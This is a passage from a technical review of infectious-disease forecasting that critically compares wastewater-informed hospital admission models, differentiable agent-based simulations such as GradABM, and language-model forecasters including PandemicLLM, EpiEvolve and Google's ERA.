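The prior for that typical noise level is centred on 1. At that level, 95% of readings fall between one-seventh and seven times the expected concentration. One reading from such a plant provides very little information, but many readings from many plants can still show a trend. The model estimates how noisy each plant is and gives noisier plants less weight, much as the South Carolina model does with unreliable signals.

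Wastewater provides almost no information about the absolute number of infections. The prior for $G$ runs from about $10^5$ to $10^{13}$ genomes per infection, so the same concentration could come from a few infections or a huge number. The model instead estimates the level from admissions and a prior that puts the hospitalisation probability near 1%, with a 95% range of roughly 0.6% to 1.8%. Wastewater can add information about growth and decline, so if a laboratory changed its method without getting a new label in the data, infections could appear to jump.

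Laboratories can't measure concentrations below a detection limit. Dropping those samples would make quiet periods look busier than they were, and replacing them with a fixed number would treat a guess as a measurement. The model instead uses the probability of getting any value below the limit:

$$\Pr(c_{ijt}<\text{LOD}_{ijt})=\Phi\left(\frac{\log\text{LOD}_{ijt}-\log\left[M_{ij}\,C_i(t)\right]}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

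LOD is the limit of detection and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a noise level of 1, a sample should fall below the limit 76% of the time if the expected concentration is half the limit, but only 8% of the time if it is four times the limit. A run of undetected samples is therefore good evidence that infections are low, but doesn't show exactly how many there are.

Before fitting, the software also drops as outliers any readings more than three standard deviations from the average and any that follow an unusually fast change (with a threshold of two standard deviations). The modellers chose both thresholds by looking at the data. The second is fairly strict and could remove the sharp rise at the start of a surge.

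### When sewage and hospitals disagree

If concentrations double over a month while admissions stay flat, something in the model has to account for the difference. One candidate is the hospitalisation probability, which can change every week in the version with wastewater:

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{hosp}}(t)=\text{logit}\,\mu+\delta_H(t),\qquad \delta_H(t)=\varphi_H\,\delta_H(t-1)+\epsilon_{Ht}$$

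Here $\mu$ is the long-run probability. Halving $p_{\text{hosp}}$ would let the model fit twice as many infections to the same number of patients. An estimated fall in $p_{\text{hosp}}$ could reflect a milder variant, better vaccine coverage or a shift of infections toward younger people. It could also reflect a change in how much virus each infected person sheds, since the model keeps $G$ fixed. CDC acknowledges that the model can't tell these causes apart, so the estimated fall does not establish that infections became less severe.

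The priors make such changes unlikely. They favour weekly deviations of about 1% of the probability's value, for example from 1.00% to 1.01%, because the modellers wanted the probability to move only when the data strongly suggested a change. The prior for $\varphi_H$ also averages about 0.01, so a deviation hardly carries over to the next week. For the probability to stay halved, it would need a new deviation of the same size every week. In the weeks being forecast, $p_{\text{hosp}}$ returns almost immediately to $\mu$. If infections had become milder halfway through the fitting period, $\mu$ would partly reflect the earlier, more severe period, and the forecast could be too high.

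Other parts of the model may therefore absorb much of the disagreement. The model can estimate more noise in the wastewater readings, or falling infections among people outside the sampled sewers. As in the influenza severity model, a flexible quantity can allow a good fit to two conflicting sources. Plotting the estimated $p_{\text{hosp}}$, noise levels and local deviations over time would be a simple check for this.

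### CDC's test in the winter of 2023–24

The code and documentation in CDC's *Bayesian generative modeling for heterogeneous wastewater data applied to COVID-19 forecasting* describe a test on 22 weekly forecast dates, from 16 October 2023 to 11 March 2024. On each date, the modellers forecast hospital admissions with and without wastewater data, drew 2,000 possible futures from each fitted model and scored them. They also compared the model with others in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Johnson (2024) archived the code as *wastewater-informed-covid-forecasting* in December 2024.

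The team had also submitted live forecasts to the hub from 5 February to 29 April 2024, using an earlier version of the model. These overlap with only the last six of the 22 dates, so they provide little evidence of how it performed in the autumn and early winter. The live system ran every Saturday evening and covered the whole country, the states, Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. The team used the version with admissions only when a place had no wastewater data from the past 90 days, its readings looked wrong, or the model failed its reliability checks. If that version also had problems, the team submitted nothing for that place.

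These rules are sensible for an agency, but they complicate the comparison with other hub models. The accuracy of the submitted forecasts depends partly on people's decisions about where to trust wastewater data, and a team can improve its average accuracy by leaving out places where its model fails.

The comparison with and without wastewater is closer to an ablation, but it changes three things at once. The admissions-only version omits the wastewater data, keeps $p_{\text{hosp}}$ constant and treats the whole state as one population. Fixing the probability was reasonable because admissions alone can't separate a change in severity from a change in infections, and it probably makes little difference given the tight priors. The subpopulations in the wastewater version could matter more, because their separate epidemics change how much random variation the model predicts. That could widen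 or narrow its forecast ranges even if the wastewater data contained no useful information.

A cleaner version would keep the model's whole structure and remove only the wastewater likelihood. The modellers could also run the full model on scrambled wastewater readings, as McDonald and colleagues did with their indicators.

A smaller concern is timing. CDC based the current prior for $\gamma$ on fits to five states from March 2023 to March 2024, a period that includes all 22 forecast dates. If the test used the same prior, both versions had some information from the future. That would make both look better against the other hub models, but it should affect the comparison between the two versions less.

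Outsiders can't fully reproduce the test because the wastewater data are not public. At the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, some of the same researchers have since started *evalwwforecasts* (Johnson and Abbott), another evaluation of forecasts with and without wastewater data.

### A strong correlation without better forecasts in Germany

Radermacher, Thiel and colleagues (2025), in *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany*, added wastewater to five simpler models. They used data from June 2022 to the end of 2023 from 135 treatment plants. Sampling was careful by the standards of the field. Machines collected sewage every hour for a day, usually twice a week, and the project corrected each reading for the volume of water:

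$$\text{corrected reading}=\text{raw reading}\times\frac{\text{flow on the sampling day}}{\text{usual dry-weather flow}}$$

If rain doubles the flow and halves the concentration, correcting for flow restores the original figure. The project then combined each week's two samples into one value and averaged the values across plants, weighted by population. But the number of active plants ranged from 28 to 133, so the national average did not always cover the same places.

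The correlation between wastewater and hospital admissions on the same day was 0.81 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.87). Shifting admissions by eight days raised it to 0.86 (0.78 to 0.90). The intervals overlap considerably, and combining two sampling days blurs the timing by up to two days. Wastewater probably led admissions, but the lead of "up to eight days" is a rough figure.

The researchers then forecast hospital admissions over 68 separate weeks. The table shows the average percentage error. ARIMA predicts a series from its own past values and past forecast errors, usually after converting the series to changes from one value to the next. The linear and ridge regressions mainly extend a line through the last seven days.

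| Model | Without wastewater | With wastewater |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.76% | 5.42% |
| Ridge regression | 8.05% | 8.05% |
| Linear regression | 8.47% | 8.50% |
| Random forest | 8.54% | 6.62% |
| XGBoost (gradient boosting) | 8.68% | 7.33% |

The best model was an ARIMA that used only past admissions. Adding wastewater data made its forecasts slightly worse, and its 95% intervals covered 92% of outcomes instead of 94%, despite being a little wider.

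The two tree-based models had lower errors with wastewater data, by 22% for the random forest and 16% for XGBoost. Radermacher and colleagues did not count these as improvements because the 95% intervals around the average errors overlapped. That rule is too strict, since two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. For the random forest, a rough calculation that treats the two sets of errors as independent gives a p-value of about 0.06, and a paired comparison might well give a lower one. It matters more to a forecaster that, even with wastewater data, the random forest had a much larger error than ARIMA without them.

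The target also favoured models based on past admissions. It was a seven-day moving average, and forecasts were scored from one to seven days ahead. For the one-day-ahead forecast, six of the seven days in the average were already known. Across all seven forecasts, 43% of the daily figures in the target came from before the forecast was made. The researchers also assumed that hospital data arrived complete and on time, which removes one of the main reasons to use wastewater.

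Adding wastewater and admissions data from six German states to the training set did not help. The random forest's error was 11.1% and XGBoost's was 11.3%. By contrast, pooling data from different places had greatly improved Flusion.

### Granger causality and the Virginia forecasts

The Virginia study *EpiFlow* reports clear gains from wastewater. It first used Granger causality to test whether wastewater helped to predict admissions. One series "Granger-causes" another if its past values improve predictions of the second series over those made from the second's own past alone. The method is the linear counterpart of the transfer entropy that Delussu, Tizzoni and Gauvin applied to phone data.

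The test uses a vector autoregression (VAR), a pair of equations in which each series depends on the past two weeks of both:

$$\begin{aligned}h_t&=c_h+\sum_{p=1}^{2}\left(a_p\,h_{t-p}+b_p\,v_{t-p}\right)+\text{error}\\ v_t&=c_v+\sum_{p=1}^{2}\left(f_p\,h_{t-p}+g_p\,v_{t-p}\right)+\text{error}\end{aligned}$$

Here $h$ is weekly admissions and $v$ is viral activity in wastewater, measured relative to each plant's own low baseline. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both zero, past viral activity adds nothing to a prediction based on past admissions. The researchers fitted the equations with and without these two terms and compared the fits. They then shuffled the wastewater values many times to see how large an improvement chance could produce.

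They repeated the Granger causality test in a moving window, usually 10 to 16 weeks long. Wastewater mostly led admissions by one or two weeks during surges. At other times the relation weakened, ran in both directions or reversed. Granger causality tests whether one series helps predict another, so a reversal means that admissions helped predict wastewater levels, not that hospital patients caused the virus in the sewers. Both series depend on the same infections.

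Some of these results may be false positives. The test used smoothed wastewater data, and a smooth series can follow another by chance far more easily than a shuffled one. The seven-week filter that the study illustrates also uses data from before and after each week, so a "past" value may already include later readings. Mellor and colleagues warn about the same problem with centred averages. The forecasts avoid this problem because the researchers smoothed the data again each week using only the readings collected so far.

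They forecast admissions for five regions and the whole state between October 2021 and December 2023. About half of Virginia's population lived in areas served by the 36 sampled plants, of which 13 provided two samples a week and the rest one. The table shows how often 95% forecast intervals contained the outcome four weeks ahead:

| Phase | Forecasts | ARIMA, admissions only | ARIMA plus wastewater | VAR with wastewater |
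|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 167 | 43.1% | 43.7% | 65.9% |
| Plateau | 28 | 64.3% | 32.1% | 82.1% |
| Decline | 225 | 56.0% | 43.1% | 72.9% |

The VAR had the best coverage in every phase. It also had the lowest WIS after the US public health emergency ended in May 2023, so its better coverage did not come just from wider ranges. But its coverage during surges was far below 95%. Its coverage was higher than ARIMA's by 23 percentage points in surges and by 17 or 18 in the other phases. The difference between these gains is modest, given that there were only 28 plateau forecasts.

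The middle column casts doubt on how much of this gain came from wastewater. With wastewater added, ARIMA covered only one more of the 167 outcomes in surges, and its coverage fell in the other two phases. This comparison isolates the effect of wastewater better because both models belong to the same family, whereas the VAR differs from ARIMA in structure as well as data. For example, ARIMA chooses how many past weeks to use and whether to work with changes, while the VAR always uses two past weeks of each series.

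The researchers fitted the VAR's first equation without the two wastewater terms for the Granger test, but they didn't score its forecasts for comparison with the full VAR's. If those forecasts were nearly as accurate, most of the advantage would come from the simpler structure.

The researchers also tested the effect of reporting delays by withholding the latest one or two weeks of wastewater data. The VAR's forecasts got worse but still beat ARIMA's. This could mean that older wastewater readings are still useful, or that the VAR would beat ARIMA without any readings. Even without a delay, the VAR's four-week-ahead forecasts rely heavily on its own predictions of future wastewater data.

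### Two tests in New York

Hill, Alazawi and colleagues (2023), in *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations superior to cases*, used wastewater data in a regression to predict new hospital admissions in New York State ten days ahead. They report a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and observed admissions, and better predictions than with case data. According to Syracuse University's *Research Shows Wastewater Testing Improves Predictions for COVID-19 Hospital Admissions* (2023), hospitals could use the model to judge whether they will have space for new patients.

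A correlation of 0.77 means that predictions account for about 59% of the variation in admissions. The study also reports an average difference of only 0.013 admissions per 100,000 people, but this measures bias, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The main comparison, with cases and test positivity, is useful to an agency deciding which surveillance to keep. It doesn't show that wastewater improves on recent admissions, which hospitals already know and which beat every other model in the German study.

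A later test in the same state compares wastewater with admissions directly. *Retrospective Forecasting of COVID-19 Hospitalizations in New York State*, a 2025 conference poster by Gorin, Pei and colleagues, describes an SEIR model of the state's counties linked by commuting. The model separates infected people who will need hospital care from those who won't. An ensemble adjustment Kalman filter corrects the model as new data arrive, and each correction can change the transmission rate, the share of infections that lead to hospital admission and the scale of the wastewater signal. The share admitted can therefore change over time much more freely than in wwinference.

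The researchers made weekly forecasts throughout 2023 and 2024, from one to eight weeks ahead, with and without wastewater data. For the whole state, the version with wastewater did better at every horizon. County results were mixed, and the admissions-only version was more accurate in some counties. These results are preliminary, and the poster gives no numerical scores, so the size of the gain is unclear.

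At least part of the statewide gain in New York came from fewer false alarms, whereas most discussion of wastewater concerns early warning of real surges. Without wastewater data, the model often overestimated admissions and predicted surges that never came. An SEIR model can fit a small random rise in admissions as the start of exponential growth, and the error grows over an eight-week forecast. If virus levels in wastewater stay flat at the same time, that is evidence against a surge.

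### Comparing the four tests

| Study | Forecasts without wastewater used | Horizon | Result with wastewater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radermacher and colleagues, Germany | Past admissions, same types of model | 1–7 days | Best model slightly worse, tree-based models better |
| *EpiFlow*, Virginia | Past admissions, ARIMA | Up to 4 weeks | VAR better, ARIMA no better |
| Hill and colleagues, New York | Cases and test positivity | 10 days | Better |
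| Gorin and colleagues, New York | Past admissions, same SEIR model | 1–8 weeks | Better statewide, mixed by county |

The scores can't be ranked because a percentage error, a coverage rate and a correlation measure different things. The baselines matter more. Wastewater looks best when compared with case data or with a model that makes poor use of past admissions, and worst when compared with a well-fitted ARIMA model over a few days, when the recent hospital trend is a very good guide. The German and Virginian ARIMA results are both consistent with this, even though the two studies reach opposite conclusions about wastewater.

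The New York result suggests that wastewater may help more at longer horizons, but the Virginia comparison at four weeks supports this only if the VAR's advantage came from the wastewater data. Model structure could also explain the difference. An SEIR model can turn a small error in current infections into a large error two months later, so a second measurement can help it more than it can help ARIMA.

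*Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring*, a 2026 review, describes a model whose results varied by location, much like the mixed county results. The model used wastewater and environmental data to forecast COVID-19 cases at two sites. Its error was 21% lower than a naive forecast's at one site, but the improvement was negligible at the other. A state average can hide differences this large.

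### Why correlation and lead time are not enough

What wastewater adds to admissions data depends on three correlations. Let $r_h$ be the correlation between current admissions and admissions a week from now, $r_w$ the correlation between current wastewater and those future admissions, and $r_{hw}$ the correlation between current admissions and current wastewater. Adding wastewater to a linear regression increases the share of variation it explains by

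$$\Delta R^2=\frac{\left(r_w-r_h\,r_{hw}\right)^2}{1-r_{hw}^2}$$

If current admissions have a correlation of $r_h=0.95$ with future admissions, they leave 9.75% of the variation in future admissions unexplained. Suppose wastewater has a correlation of $r_w=0.86$ with future admissions. If its correlation with current admissions, $r_{hw}$, is 0.90, adding it reduces the unexplained share only to 9.74%, which is almost no improvement. If $r_{hw}$ is 0.80, the unexplained share falls to about 7%, and the typical error falls by 15%. Wastewater correlates equally strongly with future admissions in both cases, but it adds much information beyond current admissions only in the second.

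This matches Radermacher and colleagues' main explanation for their result, that the two series are largely redundant. The German correlations alone can't show whether this explanation is right, because they describe noisy daily data, while the models used smoothed data.

An unstable relation between wastewater levels and admissions is at least as plausible an explanation. German admissions were highest in late September 2022, while wastewater levels were highest in December 2023. A regression fitted in 2022 would have predicted far too many patients a year later. The researchers refitted most of their models on the latest 70 days to cope with such changes, but a short window leaves less data to estimate the relation from. The Virginia model has the same trade-off, since a 12-week window leaves ten usable weeks for estimating the five coefficients in the admissions equation.

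Correlations over a whole epidemic also mostly reflect large waves, so they can mislead, like the Google queries that matched flu only because both were seasonal. *EpiFlow* also points out that sewage mainly reflects how many people are currently infected, whereas admissions count new patients. Its researchers plan to try forecasting the number of patients in hospital instead, which may relate more closely to wastewater.

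Reporting delays can erase wastewater's lead over hospital admissions. At the default values in wwinference, virus enters the sewer about 5.5 days after infection, and admission follows at about 12 days. If a laboratory result takes six days to reach the forecaster, the newest wastewater reading reflects infections from 11 or 12 days ago. Admissions reported without delay reflect infections from about 12 days ago, so wastewater has almost no lead. If hospital reports arrive a week late, wastewater again leads by about a week.

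The lead time also varies. Radermacher and colleagues cite a Canadian study that found leads of up to 15 days for the Delta variant and 7 to 10 days for Omicron, and a study of 40 US states that found leads of 2 to 12 days. *Wastewater-based surveillance as a tool for monitoring and estimating COVID-19 incidence* (Abunijela, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) describes wastewater's responsiveness relative to case reporting as not well enough understood, even for Germany, which now has several years of national data. A regression that assumes a fixed lead will use the wrong week's reading when the lead changes.

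Even a perfect, immediate wastewater measurement can only detect infections that have already happened. Admissions seven days from now will come mostly from people who caught the virus about five days ago, and some of that virus is already in the sewers. Admissions 28 days from now will come mostly from infections that are about 16 days in the future. Wastewater can improve the estimate of how fast the epidemic is growing, but a 28-day forecast also depends on whether that growth continues.

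Wastewater data are probably more useful where hospital data are slow or missing. In Germany, a random forest given only wastewater as a predictor had an average error of 6.66%, almost the same as one that also used past admissions. However, the model predicted daily changes in the hospital admission rate and then added them up, so it needed a starting level, presumably the latest recorded rate. A region that stopped counting admissions would lose that starting level. It would also still need occasional hospital counts to detect when the same amount of virus in sewage had begun to correspond to fewer patients.

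## Agent-based simulations and language models fed with many sources

In wwinference, CDC's modellers had to write equations for how infections lead to each kind of record. GradABM and PandemicLLM avoid this. GradABM uses a neural network to convert many data sources into settings for a simulation of individual people, and PandemicLLM turns its sources into text for a language model. Both can take almost any kind of data, but it isn't easy to tell what a given source contributes.

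### Why simulations of individuals are hard to fit

An agent-based model uses random draws to determine which of its simulated people catch the infection. There is usually no practical formula for the probability of the observed data under such a model, so modellers run it with many settings and keep those whose results best match the data. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes 1,000 runs for three parameters and a million for six. One run can take hours with standard software, and several days for a large model.

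Fitting an agent-based simulation would be much faster with a gradient, which measures how the error changes when each parameter changes slightly. But the gradient is hard to calculate because each simulated person either catches the virus or doesn't. Raising the chance of infection from 10% to 12% may change nothing in one run, while in another it infects someone who starts a new outbreak. Some modellers therefore fit a simpler SEIR model and copy its parameters into the simulation, although the two models may behave differently.

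Each extra data source adds work. To fit a symptom survey as well as deaths, a modeller would have to simulate who develops symptoms and who answers the survey, then find parameter values that match both the survey and the death data.

### One training step in GradABM

*Differentiable Agent-based Epidemiology* (Chopra, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2022) describes GradABM, a fast simulation with a usable gradient. It stores people and their contacts as large arrays, so a graphics processor can update everyone at once. GradABM simulated 133 days for 800,000 people in four seconds, about 300 times faster than standard software.

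For COVID-19 in one county, a training step works as follows:

1. A neural network called CalibNN takes in the county's data and produces the reproduction number, the death rate and the share of people infected at the start. A formula keeps each parameter $\theta$ between a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$:

$$\theta=\theta_L+(\theta_U-\theta_L)\,\sigma(o)$$

Here $o$ is the network's raw output and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The reproduction number is limited to between 1 and 8, so a raw output of −1.5 gives 2.28.

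2. The simulation runs forward with these parameters. Each day, a susceptible person's chance of infection is

$$q=1-\exp\Big(-\sum_j\lambda_j\Big)$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the rate of transmission from contact $j$. Three infectious contacts with rates of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 give a 9.5% chance.

3. The software calculates the loss $L$, the mean squared difference between simulated cumulative deaths $\hat y$ and recorded ones.

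4. It then works backwards through the simulation to find how the loss depends on the network's weights $\phi$, and adjusts them by a small step of size $\alpha$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial\hat y}\,\frac{\partial\hat y}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\phi},\qquad \phi_{\text{new}}=\phi-\alpha\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}$$

The middle factor, $\partial\hat y/\partial\theta$, is the one that an ordinary agent-based model can't supply. GradABM obtains it by replacing each yes-or-no infection with a number between 0 and 1, a method called Gumbel-softmax:

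$$z=\sigma\left(\frac{\log\frac{q}{1-q}+g}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $g$ is random noise, and a smaller $\tau$ pushes $z$ closer to 0 or 1. With $g=1.5$ and $\tau=0.5$, raising $q$ from 10% to 12% raises $z$ from 0.20 to 0.27. A yes-or-no draw with the same noise would leave the person uninfected both times, so it would not show which way to adjust the parameters. *DEpiABS* (2026), which describes a later simulator of the same type, says the loss of realism from using fractional values is typically negligible.

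Unlike an evidence synthesis, GradABM has to reproduce deaths but not its extra sources, the survey and the insurance claims. If those two sources conflict, the trained network can give one of them no weight, and the modeller may never find out. Deaths alone also can't distinguish many mild infections from fewer severe ones, so the network's parameters could be wrong even if they give good forecasts. *DEpiABS* criticises networks of this kind for bringing a black box back into a model that could otherwise be inspected.

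Fitting to cumulative deaths is another weakness, as King and colleagues showed for Ebola.

### What GradABM's tests compared

Chopra and colleagues forecast COVID-19 deaths and influenza-like illness one to four weeks ahead in ten Massachusetts counties. They made the COVID-19 forecasts from nine dates in spring and summer 2020, and the influenza forecasts from nine dates in the winter of 2017–18. For COVID-19, the network received five signals, including insurance claims and Facebook symptom surveys. For influenza, it received 14 series of Google symptom searches. Census and SafeGraph data determined the simulated population and its contacts.

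The table gives normalised error, which is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the actual values, and root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Method | COVID-19, normalised error | COVID-19, RMSE | Influenza, normalised error | Influenza, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values and random search | 8.75 | 689.9 | 0.57 | 2.03 |
| Parameters from a simpler model | 2.21 | 121.9 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
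| GradABM without the network or its data | 2.39 | 205.1 | 0.88 | 2.97 |
| GradABM, one network per county | 1.15 | 67.1 | 0.50 | 1.78 |
| GradABM, one network for all counties | 0.97 | 51.0 | 0.41 | 1.47 |

The shared network had the lowest error for both diseases. But its normalised error for COVID-19, 0.97, is barely better than the 1 that a forecast of zero deaths every week would get. The lower limit of 1 on the reproduction number may have contributed to the high error, because deaths in Massachusetts fell for much of the test period. The influenza result is much better, but for both diseases the network was compared only with other ways to set an agent-based model's parameters. A forecast that repeated the latest figure would have been a more informative baseline.

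No version removes just one data source. The version in the third row drops the neural network and all its data together, so the fall in COVID-19 RMSE from 205 to 67 could come from the network or the data. Chopra and colleagues suggest that the network also reduces overfitting, which would help even if the surveys and claims were useless. Giving the network only past deaths would separate the two explanations.

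The last two rows use the same types of data, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing a network across counties. Sharing reduced RMSE by 24% for COVID-19 and 17% for influenza, much as joint training across states helped Flusion. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results for separate networks varied widely over five runs.

The tests also used fully revised data. This matters particularly for insurance claims, because McDonald and colleagues found that one claims indicator improved case forecasts only with final figures.

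GradABM's speed is better established than its accuracy. Chopra and colleagues used GradABM to rebuild JUNE, a simulation of 55 million people in England, and cut the processor time needed to fit it from 100,000 hours to 12. The new version matched London's first-wave deaths about as well as the original.

### PandemicLLM

PandemicLLM, which Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing real-time infectious disease forecasting using large language models*, present in its published form, doesn't simulate transmission. It treats forecasting as a question about a passage of text. The preprint, *Advancing Real-time Pandemic Forecasting Using Large Language Models* (2024), explains how the researchers turned four types of data into a prompt of about 300 words for each state and week:

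| Data | Form in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Population, health system and political affiliation | The state's rank, described in words |
| Public health policies | Type, strictness and change since the previous week |
| Cases, hospitalisations and vaccination | One-sentence summaries of trends, written by ChatGPT |
| Virus variants | Summaries of infectiousness, severity and resistance to immunity, plus recent trends in each variant's share |

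A small recurrent neural network also converts the hospitalisation series into a form the language model can use directly, because language models handle long strings of numbers poorly.

The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 2 to forecast hospitalisations one and three weeks ahead as one of five categories: substantial decrease, moderate decrease, stable, moderate increase or substantial increase. They argue that categories are less sensitive to reporting errors and easier for officials to use. The model gives a probability for each category, but a hospital can't work out how many beds it will need, even from a confident forecast of a substantial increase.

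The preprint tested the model on all 50 states for 16 weeks between September 2022 and January 2023. The version with 7 billion parameters chose the right category 55.4% of the time one week ahead and 45.4% three weeks ahead. The version with 13 billion did slightly better, at 56.0% and 46.4%. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy was higher when the model gave its chosen category a higher probability, which makes those probabilities useful.

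In the ablations, the recurrent network produced the largest gain, improving accuracy by 17% to 24%. The prompt already described recent trends in words, so most of this gain probably came from representing the numbers better rather than from new information. Variant data test the value of adding a source more directly. Adding them improved the forecasts without retraining, but the test covers only the variants of one autumn and early winter.

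The comparison with other models doesn't isolate the effect of the text sources. Du and colleagues gave the comparison neural networks and ARIMA only numerical data, with no information on policies or variants, so both the data and the type of model differed. Including an LSTM with simple numerical codes for policies and variant shares would have helped separate the two effects.

Language models can also use movement data. In *EpiLLM*, Gong, Zheng and Gu (2025) combined this data with case counts and report significantly better COVID-19 forecasts than those from existing methods.

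A newer system built on PandemicLLM shows how much a change in design can achieve with the same sources. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *EpiEvolve*, kept the trained language model fixed but stored its past forecasts and their outcomes. Each week, the software adds similar past cases to the prompt, along with short rules drawn from repeated errors. They trained the model on data up to May 2021 and tested it over the next 81 weeks:

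| Method | Omicron BA.1 | BA.5 | BQ.1 | Whole period | Weeks to recover after a new variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC hub ensemble | 45.8% | 13.9% | 16.5% | 32.5% | – |
| PandemicLLM | 71.3% | 43.1% | 45.6% | 56.1% | 5 |
| PandemicLLM, retrained as data arrived | 70.0% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 56.6% | 5 |
| Claude, given examples in the prompt | 62.4% | 47.9% | 44.7% | 55.7% | 5 |
| EpiEvolve | 75.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 62.9% | 2 |

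EpiEvolve improved accuracy most during the BA.5 and BQ.1 periods, when PandemicLLM's accuracy dropped sharply. The improvement came from feedback on earlier errors rather than from an additional surveillance source.

The ensemble's scores are less informative. It did worse than random guessing in two periods, which is hard to reconcile with its record on numerical forecasts. Its teams were predicting numbers of admissions rather than categories. A cautious median forecast can fall into the wrong category even when its range is reasonable.

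### Training text from after the outbreak

Lu and colleagues kept later weeks out of the prompts, the stored cases and the fine-tuning, but could not remove them from the text used to train the original language model. A model trained on web pages from 2023 has probably processed many reports that Omicron filled American hospitals in January 2022. If a prompt describes a state in December 2021 where BA.1 is spreading, the model may predict an increase partly because it learned from those reports to associate BA.1 with a large wave, even if it hasn't memorised any state's figures.

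A forecaster in December 2021 had no such reports, so a test on that month could make the model look better than it would be in a new outbreak. The test could also overstate the value of the variant data, because the variant's name may trigger the association.

The test in the PandemicLLM preprint largely avoids this problem because it began in September 2022, the month Meta gives as the cutoff for LLaMA 2's main training text. A test that starts in June 2021, like Lu and colleagues', does not avoid it if the language model has the same cutoff or a later one.

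Claude had probably been trained on text about the whole period, yet it did no better overall than PandemicLLM, which suggests that knowledge of later events doesn't guarantee a good forecast. However, nobody had fine-tuned Claude for this task, so that knowledge could still have raised its score. Researchers could test for this by removing place names, dates and variant names from the prompts, but that would also remove some legitimate information, so a live forecast is a cleaner test.

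### Forecasting programs written by AI

Language models can also write a forecasting program instead of making the forecast themselves. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe ERA, a Google system that does this by trial and error. A language model writes a program, the system runs it and scores its forecasts on past weeks, and the language model then revises one of the programs written so far. To choose which program $u$ to revise, ERA finds the highest value of

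$$\text{rank}(u)+c\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+V(u)}$$

The first term favours programs with good scores, and the second favours programs that the search has rarely explored. Here $V(u)$ is the number of visits to program $u$ and its descendants, $N$ is the total for all programs, $|T|$ is the number of programs, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers tested ERA on the 2024–25 season of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, choosing a program for each period by its performance over the previous six weeks. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the hub ensemble's 29.1. In a separate experiment covering only three forecast dates, 14 AI-written strategies beat the ensemble. Most of them combined the methods of two existing teams.

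ERA also rewrote eight of the hub's models from short public descriptions. Six of the new versions beat the originals. The other two, which lacked external data that the original teams had used, did worse. Those data may have helped the originals, but the programs also differed in other ways.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, found that the 11% gain came from later information of a more ordinary kind. ERA's programs had used final admissions figures, while the hub's teams had only preliminary ones. Bracher and Funk grouped the forecasts by how much the latest figure later changed:

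| Later revision to the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS relative to the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

When the figures hardly changed, ERA and the ensemble were equally accurate. ERA's advantage was largest where the ensemble's teams had started from badly wrong data. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for 20% of the total gain, and forecasts dated 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28%. Aygün and colleagues noted that they had ignored differences in the data available at the time, but they attributed the gain to better prediction.

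A revised version of the system then competed live in the 2025–26 season, before final figures or later news reports existed. Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* that its ensemble of AI-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC hub ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV. Bracher and Funk note that the ensemble topped the leaderboard for all three diseases. CDC (2026) included Google's influenza ensemble among the models in its February forecasts.

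The live success shows that AI-written programs can compete with the best human teams without access to later information. It doesn't confirm the original 11%, because the researchers had changed the system to combine many programs instead of selecting one, and rankings can change a lot between seasons. The comparison provides little evidence about data sources, because it sets one ensemble against another without removing any source from either.

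The quality of the language model also matters. When Aygün and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro in another experiment, on influenza, WIS fell from 93 to 73. The improvement required no new surveillance data, but the scores come from the same validation weeks that guided the search.

More recent systems let a language model choose among forecasting methods. *EpiGuard* (2026) combines an assessment of written evidence with a pool of forecasting models. In a case study of cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, it used 12 weeks of case counts and predicted a rise before the official outbreak notice. The case study covered only one outbreak, which researchers already knew about, so it doesn't measure how often the system would raise a false alarm.

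### Following 5,000 people in a simulated Ohio

An agent-based model can also provide an artificial epidemic for testing a simpler forecasting method. *Local dynamical survival analysis and human sensor networks for epidemic tracking* (Richter, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) used a detailed simulation of Ohio, with about 11 million people, to test a data collection method the researchers call a human sensor network. Health workers would repeatedly test a random sample of 5,000 people instead of counting reported cases.

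Their method fits an SEIR model to the dates on which these people become infected, become infectious and recover. If $S(t)$ and $I(t)$ are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infectious, the infection dates contribute

$$\prod_{i\ \text{infected}}\beta\,I(t_i)\,S(t_i)\;\times\prod_{i\ \text{not infected}}S(t_{\text{end}})$$

to the likelihood for people who were susceptible at the start. Each person infected at time $t_i$ adds a term to the first product, and each person still uninfected at the end of the observation period adds one to the second. Other terms cover the times to becoming infectious and recovering. The researchers refitted the model to each week of data and forecast the following week.

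They first tested the method on epidemics simulated with the SEIR equations it assumes, and it worked. Its 95% intervals contained the true share of susceptible people in 93% to 96% of runs, and did slightly better for infectious people.

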